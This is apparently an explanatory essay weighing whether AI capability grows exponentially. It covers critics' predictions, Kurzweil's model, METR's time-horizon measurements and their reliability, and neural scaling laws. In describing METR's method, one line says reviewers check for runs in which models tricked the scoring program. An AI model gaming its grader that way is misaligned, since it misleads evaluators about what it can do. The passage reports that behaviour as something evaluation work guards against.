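Marcus made his argument easier to check by naming things that no machine could do in 2015. None could pass an eighth-grade science exam or write an essay good enough to pass a freshman composition class. Translation programs couldn't answer basic questions about the text they had just translated. He didn't say machines would never do these things. He set no pass marks, so it is difficult to date exactly when they succeeded.

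Success on the science exam is the easiest to put a date on. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, reported that its program Aristo had correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam. Aristo combined several methods, but language models trained on large amounts of text produced most of its late improvement.

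OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2023 chatbots built on much larger language models could do the other two: write a passable freshman essay, and translate a text and then discuss it. Marcus also wanted a machine that could read everything on the Web about war and plan a decent campaign, but there is no agreed test for that.

Brooks gave a similar example in 2017. He wrote that a program that labelled a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee or roughly how far a person can throw one. That was true of labelling programs, but chatbots that accept pictures now answer such questions easily.

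The systems that passed these tests came from better learning algorithms, more data and far more computing power. Their developers didn't first have to work out what evolution had built into the brain. Marcus's bet was therefore wrong for the tasks he had used to illustrate it. He was also wrong that big data was not bringing machines appreciably closer to processing natural language. He may still be right that strong AI requires something more.

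A much older forecast suggests how long the lag was. In 1949 the computer scientist Edmund Berkeley was impressed that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could do 500 multiplications a second, and he imagined machines that would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks cited this in a 1988 article as an example of inflated hopes. In *AI: great expectations* (2025), he revisits that article and accepts that the stenographers and translators have arrived, though the psychiatrists haven't. By his figures, the machines that do this work multiply about 100 billion times as fast as the computers Berkeley knew. They also rely on more than fifty years of AI research.

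Berkeley's example partly fits the critics' view, since hardware improved for decades before machines could translate well. But it also fits Moravec's view that some abilities need a very large amount of computing before they work at all. If Moravec is right, translation was poor in 1990 partly because computers weren't powerful enough, and AI was limited by its hardware rather than lagging behind it. The long plateau in speech recognition also fits both views.

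### What Marcus and LeCun argue now

By May 2026 Marcus was disputing the conclusions people drew from a graph that does show exponential growth. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. This length had reached about 16 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus accepts that the length has been doubling and calls Mythos "awfully good at coding", but objects to what people infer from this.

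Marcus's main objection is reliability. A system that fails half the time is of limited use unless somebody checks its work, and he points out that the results look much less impressive at 80 percent success and that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent. METR (2026) also warns that the measure isn't the length of time an AI can work independently, and gives a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5.

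The length of the tasks an AI system can handle depends heavily on how reliable it must be. Suppose, as a simple model, that a system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task and succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks. It would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, 95 percent on tasks of 71 minutes and 99 percent on tasks of 14 minutes. Extending that 99 percent reliability from 14 minutes to 16 hours would take about six doublings, or about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that Bengio and colleagues report.

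If this model is roughly right, unreliability delays useful AI without changing the shape of the curve. Marcus could dispute that conclusion in two ways. First, some errors may not become rarer as models improve, in which case the task lengths at high reliability would grow more slowly than the length at 50 percent. Second, the doubling itself may stop. He calls the assumption that it will continue the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby doubles its weight in its first four months, and if it kept doubling at that rate, a baby born at 8 pounds would pass a trillion pounds at age 12. He suggests that shortages of energy or chips might slow AI down, or that some problems may be beyond current methods. These are plausible reasons for growth to end eventually, but we can't use them to predict when it will.

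Marcus was still making the reliability argument in November 2026. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), a post mostly about finance, he acknowledges a case that things are improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. He also admits that AI companies kept their high valuations for much longer than he had expected.

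Marcus also disputes where the recent progress came from. He thinks much of it probably comes from symbolic tools, which are programs that follow explicit rules, such as code interpreters and verifiers. He considers this further vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines such tools with neural networks. His account would explain why models do so well at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But he doesn't measure how much the tools contribute, and engineers built them without waiting for a better understanding of evolution.

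But Marcus has moved his boundary between narrow and general ability. In 2015 he classed chess and route planning as narrow, and gave essays and science exams as examples of what general AI still couldn't do. In 2026 he treats much of software design as a specialised skill. If every task that machines master is then classed as narrow, progress towards strong AI will always look small.

He does have a principled reply. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that high benchmark scores can't show that a system has this competence. The definition is reasonable, and similar ones predate today's language models. But without a way to measure such competence, nobody can show that it has grown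 linearly either.

Marcus made one testable prediction. He guessed that Mythos would score under 20 percent, and perhaps under 10, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that AI can do.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying before he left Meta in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He could be right even if language models improve exponentially for years, as long as they level off below human ability. The article finds that scaling sceptics believe evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient that training on text can't recreate. Marcus made a similar argument in 2015. The article also finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, so LeCun's claim is a forecast that nobody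 has yet been able to test.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up pretty well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

Brooks gives himself a mixed result on language models. He had predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. He counts language models, which people generally accepted as the next big thing in 2023. The score is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning. Brooks now sees real progress in coding assistants, though he calls this a narrow field. He expects future gains to come from mechanisms that keep language models "boxed in", since more training doesn't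 necessarily make them better.

Self-driving cars were Davenport's main example of slow progress. He quoted the computer scientist Manuela Veloso, who said they had been "just around the corner" for thirty years. Her description is out of date, because Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had service in five major American cities in 2025, but the cars still need human help. When a power cut hit San Francisco that December, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but so many sent requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks takes this as evidence that companies haven't delivered what they originally promised, a car that needs no human help.

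The critics' case is strongest for robots that do physical work. In 2017 Marcus named domestic robots among the things that AI was still far from achieving, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017). Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no robot would carry a parcel from a van into a house. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he declares both predictions correct 18 months early because he has seen no solid demonstration of even one of the elderly-care tasks and no plausible demonstration of the delivery.

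Brooks is scoring his own predictions, but "no earlier than" predictions fairly test whether he was too pessimistic, because a sudden advance would have proved him wrong. Robot builders could buy the same faster chips as everyone else, so ability in this field seems to have lagged well behind the hardware. Brooks attributes some of this lag to problems that more computing can't fix by itself. He thinks robots need new kinds of mechanical systems before they can walk safely near people, and that the companies trying to teach them dexterity are collecting the wrong data.

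## The view that AI capability is itself growing exponentially

Sixteen years before Brooks complained of "exponentialism", *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) offered a reason for exponential growth to continue. It argues that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to build the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so better computers speed up work on their successors.

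Kurzweil models this with two quantities, the computing power a dollar buys (*V*) and the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers (*W*). He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*W*, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*<sub>2</sub>*V*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*W*, which is the equation on Brooks's slides with *k* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>, so both quantities grow exponentially. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, which makes *k* rise. He calls the result a double exponential, meaning the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

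Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He accepted that any one technology follows an S-curve, but expected engineers to switch to a new one as the old one approached its limit. By his count they had already done so four times, and integrated circuits were the fifth technology.

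Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially after 2001, but its doubling time stopped shrinking. If it had kept shrinking, it would be well under a year by now. Epoch AI's estimates since 2006 range from 1.7 to 2.5 years.

Kurzweil says people fail to notice exponential growth while the quantity is small because they take what he calls the "intuitive linear" view. In the 1980s the internet doubled twice in two years, from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, and the public didn't notice. Everybody noticed a decade later, when it grew at the same rate from 20 million to 80 million.

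AI capability could have been doubling unnoticed during the field's slow decades, as the internet was in the 1980s. But anyone could check the internet's growth by counting nodes, and nobody had a comparable count for AI.

### From hardware to ability

Kurzweil used computing hardware as a proxy for AI capability. He estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023.

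Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2023, but it didn't. Nvidia's H100, which cost far more than $1,000 that year, has a peak speed only a twentieth of his estimate for the brain. That is still about ten times Moravec's estimate, which is 200 times lower than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil thought errors of this size hardly mattered, because under his double exponential even a thousandfold error would delay the date by only about nine years. At a constant doubling time of 1.7 years, the delay would be about 17 years.

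A bigger difficulty is that a machine as fast as a brain may still be unable to do what a brain does. Kurzweil accepts this and calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from copying the brain, first with better scanners and then, by around 2030, with robots the size of blood cells that would map it from inside. He also expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, which was only a few years early, but language models learned to do this from huge amounts of text, not through the brain-copying he had expected.

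The essay's only table on software progress covers speech recognition, a perceptual task. Between 1985 and 2000, the price of speech recognition programs fell from $5,000 to $50 and their vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. Each is a hundredfold improvement, or a doubling every 2.3 years. The time a user spent training the program fell from 180 minutes to 5. Accuracy, the measure in the table closest to the ability in dispute, is rated only as "Poor", then "Fair", then "Good", so it is impossible to calculate a doubling time for it.

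### How METR measures ability in hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed hours of skilled human work as a unit of AI capability. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. It suggests that AI agents often have more trouble with stringing together a long series of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

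The method has five steps:

1. **Collect tasks.** The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. **Time people on them.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours this is two hours, where the ordinary average is two and a half.) If there is no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.
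3. **Run the model.** METR connects it to software tools and lets it try each task several times, typically six or eight. Reviewers check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program.
4. **Fit a curve** that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. **Read off the human time** at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This is the 50% time horizon.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic function. If *t* is the human time for a task, METR's formula for the probability of success can be written as

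*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2 whatever *β* is. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimate of *h* is 12 hours, and a *β* of 0.6 roughly reproduces its fitted curve:

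| Human time for the task | (*t*/*h*)<sup>0.6</sup> | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.10 | 91% |
| 71 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 12 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 48 hours | 2.30 | 30% |

Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% time horizon of *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, or 71 minutes. If Opus 4.6 were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, the horizon would be nearly four hours. Real models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve. Marcus's complaint about reliability is therefore stronger under METR's curve than under the constant-failure model.

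### The record since GPT-4

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models. The last column is the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |
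| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 720 (12 hours) | 318–3,960 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 960 (16 hours) | Past the reliable range |

The first five rows are from METR (2026), and the interval for Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 205-fold in 35 months. That is 7.7 doublings, or one every four and a half months.

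METR calculates its published doubling times by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The result depends on the release date at which the fit starts. The last column below shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of working time, if it grew at each rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

| Models used | Doubling time | Growth per year | A month of work |
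|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | Early 2027 |

On this measure, all three rates of AI progress are far above the 1.5-fold a year at which computing per dollar has grown. The original paper, using the slowest rate and starting from weaker models, projected that AI would reach the month-long horizon in 2030.

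Growth so far appears exponential, and METR found that an exponential fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. It is less certain that growth has sped up since then, because the 89-day figure covers a short period and depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because GPT-4's estimate went down and GPT-5's went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. News reports, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), now usually give a doubling time of about four months, close to the 131-day estimate.

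Forecasters who took the trend seriously were still too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 by May. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she wrote in March that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

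### How far to trust the numbers

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to estimate the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the upper limit of its horizon is very uncertain. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. People have been timed on five of those 31, and researchers estimated how long the others would take.

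The one outright mistake found in the analysis is that, until March 2026, METR's fitting program penalised steep curves (large values of *β*). This made the strongest models' curves too flat, so they crossed the 50 percent line at too long a task length. Correcting the mistake shortened recent horizons by up to 20 percent, so the January figures in the table of models are somewhat too high for the newest models.

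METR then tried other reasonable choices on the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Allow for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes, very roughly |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |

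In the last row, a model that did better on short tasks would get a lower 50% horizon. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The model's 80% horizon, however, nearly doubles.

The result for public tasks raised the suspicion that Opus 4.6 had seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. The drop comes almost entirely from a handful of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well, so a few tasks can shift the result by hours. All these figures are inside the confidence interval, but all are below 12 hours, which suggests that the headline figure is too high.

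The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up but its slope stays the same, so the doubling time doesn't change.

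An error that affects only the long tasks would change the slope of the trend, and METR has the fewest human completion times for those tasks. If METR has overstated their length twofold, Opus 4.6's true horizon is 6 hours, and the average doubling time since GPT-4 rises only from 4.5 months to 5.2. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Opus 4.6, the doubling time rises from 3.2 months to 4.4, and most of the apparent acceleration disappears. There is therefore good evidence for growth at roughly this speed over several years, but not for the recent acceleration.

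Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some critics go further and attribute the exponential trend to measuring capability in hours.

### What a horizon does not mean

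A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over any job lasting 12 hours. METR compares models with a newly hired worker or freelancer who has never seen the project, and somebody who knows it well would often be much faster. Results also vary a lot between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for example, that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

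Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that companies can automate. In a post for METR, one of the original paper's main authors points out that a model which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. He also doubts that very long horizons have a clear meaning. People do most months-long projects with others, and the suite has no tasks that involve working with a person. A "three-year horizon" could mean that an AI system can do a three-year project alone, or that it can do one with regular guidance from a manager.

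### Are software tasks a special case?

The most serious objection to METR's case is about its tasks. Most involve software, the field where AI companies have worked hardest and had the most success. A program can check whether code works, so developers can use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on millions of coding problems. A company can turn anything METR can score automatically into training material. Benchmark builders also tend to choose tasks that they expect models to master in a year or two, which may make progress look faster than it is.

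Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that the benchmark tells people almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR admits much of the first charge. Its tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources, and rarely punish a single mistake. The second charge does less damage to the claim of exponential growth, because a biased sample mostly shifts the horizons without changing the doubling time. (It could change the doubling time if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.)

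METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested the objection by applying METR's method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and for operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends, though it warns that much of this data is less robust than the original. The horizons differed greatly in length. Those for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at seeing what was on the screen.

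A gap of that size is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons double every seven months, visual computer use is three to four years behind software. Physical work is further behind. According to METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. These results weaken the claim that AI in general can do day-long tasks, but they support the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially in more than one field. They also fit the view that perception is a weakness.

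One exception is SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes, and METR has no explanation for the lack of correlation.

Judgment is harder still to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

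### Real work at AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at their own researchers' work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents successfully monitored training runs 79 percent of the time but successfully launched them only 35 percent of the time.

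In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to challenge METR's trend. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the systems' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. An expert in the particular field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would explain part of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four.

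METR's formula can also be applied to OpenAI's figures. The calculation is rough, because it treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours and uses only those two data points for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 50% horizon grew at a rate equivalent to doubling every five months, close to METR's trend, though the horizon itself is much shorter. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Its values are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, but they are consistent with Naam's finding that progress at 80% was much slower than forecast. METR has found similar growth at 50% and 80% on its benchmark and expects the same at higher reliability. If OpenAI's experience is typical, this similarity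 won't hold for real work, and Marcus's objection about reliability would apply to the growth rate as well as the level.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Kurzweil's feedback loop was computers helping people design better computers. METR now has evidence of a similar loop in AI, from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. METR published the findings in November 2026, and The Indian Express describes them in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic scores its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

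According to Naam, about five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. A steady rise in the score therefore means exponential growth in the horizon, and a faster rise means a shorter doubling time. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's scores rather than measuring it directly.

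METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive. The models' scores didn't improve nearly 12 times as fast, so either the employees overestimated the benefit or other parts of the research limited its effect.

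Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic had METR redact some of the most important evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of it came from AI.

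## The view that exponential inputs buy linear gains

Imas and Garicano's explanation implies that AI companies have made progress largely by using ever more money and computing power. Some people go further and propose that capability generally rises with the logarithm of those resources. The resources have grown exponentially, and the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so capability would rise by about the same amount each year. This would explain why AI seemed to improve only steadily while hardware advanced much faster.

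Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this view in February 2025. He wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He listed these as mainly training compute, data and inference compute, which is the computation a model does each time somebody uses it.

If *I* is intelligence, *R* is resources and *k* is a constant, Altman's claim is roughly

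*I* = *k* log<sub>10</sub> *R*

Multiplying resources *R* by ten adds *k* to intelligence, whether *R* goes from 1 to 10 or from 1 million to 10 million. If resources grow 5-fold a year, log<sub>10</sub> *R* rises by about 0.7 a year, so intelligence rises by about 0.7*k*. Intelligence keeps rising at this rate only while the 5-fold growth lasts.

Altman gives no unit for intelligence, so nobody can check this equation directly. Most of the argument is about a similar relationship for prediction error, which researchers can check.

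### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this relationship shows that AI scales badly. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) starts with a chart that OpenAI published for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The model's accuracy on a difficult high-school mathematics competition rises in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by a constant factor. When linear gains require exponentially more resources, computer scientists usually take this as a sign that the problem is intractable, at least with the method in use. Brute-force search, which tries every possible solution in turn, often scales this way.

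Ord makes the same point about OpenAI's older models. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> and GPT-4 about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so each new model used roughly 70 times as much compute as the one before. Each was noticeably better, but Ord points out that people would expect almost anything to improve noticeably with 70 times the resources.

His paradox is that AI has improved quickly over time, yet its progress looks poor per unit of resources. AI companies could accept poor returns because they had so much room to increase spending. Even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it was within a large company's means, and might be worth the money if the resulting system could do much of the world's work.

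### What a scaling law states

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes a basic scaling law as

*L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *AC*<sup>−*α*</sup>

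where *C* is compute and *A* and *α* are positive constants. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the irreducible loss, a floor that no amount of compute can remove, because even a perfect model couldn't always guess the next word. The other term is the reducible error. If you subtract the floor and take logarithms, you get log(*L* − *L*<sub>∞</sub>) = log *A* − *α* log *C*, which is a straight line on a chart with both axes logarithmic. In language-model experiments *α* is usually small, so a large multiple of compute buys a modest fall in loss.

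Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made these laws famous in 2020. They found that loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute, with exponents that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists as 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050. Their formula set no minimum for the loss. At an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent. But the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could use cheap small models to predict how well a large one would do.

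In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the floor. Kaplan's team had recommended that developers spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. Hoffmann's team concluded that existing models were too big for the amount of text they had learned from, and trained Chinchilla to prove it. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and beat Gopher, which had 280 billion, with the same compute and four times as much data.

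Researchers are still correcting the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla version predicts poorly when the target run uses 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, and that it gets worse as the gap widens. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, blame the assumption that model size and data reduce the loss independently. They raise the sum of the two reducible terms to a fitted power, which lets size and data interact while keeping the floor and the diminishing returns. When they predicted the loss of three runs of about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly ten times the largest run in their fit, the average error was 0.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the Chinchilla formula.

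### How much compute halves the error

Suppose the reducible error is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>. To halve it, compute must grow by a factor *m* for which

*m*<sup>−0.05</sup> = 1/2, so *m* = 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1,050,000

If compute grows 5-fold a year, it takes 20 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 8.6 years to grow by the factor of a million needed to halve the error. Halving the error again takes another millionfold increase and another 8.6 years. The error falls by 7.7 percent of its remaining value each year, so improvement is close to linear for a few years, then somewhat worse than linear as the yearly gains shrink.

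Ord gets the same factor from Kaplan's chart, where cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. He says that if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had managed to halve the loss once but would "probably" not manage a third halving.

The million-fold figure depends heavily on the exponent, though, and Kaplan's 0.05 comes from a formula with no floor on the error. Under Hoffmann's formula, the reducible error falls as *C*<sup>−0.154</sup> if developers divide compute optimally between model size and data. Halving that error takes about 91 times the compute, or 2.8 years at 5-fold annual growth.

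This more favorable result applies only to the reducible part of the loss, which is much smaller than the total. Hoffmann's team estimated a floor of 1.69, and their formula gives Chinchilla a total loss of about 1.94, so only 0.25 of it was reducible. A million times more compute would lower the total to about 1.72, a fall of 11 percent. Halving the total loss would be impossible because half of 1.94 is below the floor.

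In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) show that small training runs only weakly determine the floor. They fitted a single power law to the same runs with different limits on how high the floor could be. The last two columns give the predictions of two of those fits for a run within the fitted range and for one a million times larger, about the size of the largest runs companies have done.

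| Limit on the floor | Fitted floor | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Loss at 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | Loss at 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.013 | 0.048 | 1.9 million times | 2.58 | 1.33 |
| High | 1.046 | 0.074 | 12,000 times | 2.58 | 1.60 |

The two fits predict similar losses within the range of the data but different losses far outside it. The fit with the steeper exponent predicts the higher loss for the large run because its floor is higher. An exponent quoted without its floor is therefore of little use for predicting how much better future models will be.

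The floor also weakens one of Ord's arguments. In Hoffmann's chart the loss curves slightly on two logarithmic axes, where a power law would be a straight line, and Ord concludes that returns are even worse than a power law. But a floor should make total loss curve like this even if the reducible error follows a perfect power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) makes this point and finds that leaving out the floor changes the fitted exponent almost twofold for one family of models. Ord's basic objection still holds, because with either exponent each further halving of the reducible error requires the same large multiple of compute.

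Ord's claim about algorithms is better supported. Better algorithms let developers reach a given loss with less compute, but Ord argues that they don't change how fast the compute requirement grows as the target gets harder. Ferbach and colleagues compared five training algorithms. The standard one, AdamW, needed up to 40 percent more compute than the best to reach the same loss. When they fitted the results with a formula that adds a second power law, the exponent for large runs was between 0.029 and 0.030 for all five. This supports Ord, although their models were small and a new training algorithm is only one kind of algorithmic progress.

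### From loss to test scores

Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for a similar pattern in benchmark scores, using about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, on general text.)

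That score follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points, as Altman's equation predicts. Near the top, further increases add very little.

On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to models from one period also described the next period's models well. With the same pretraining compute, newer open models could therefore do only about as well on these tests as older ones. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept scoring above the curve. This suggests that developers had found ways to improve mathematical ability without more pretraining.

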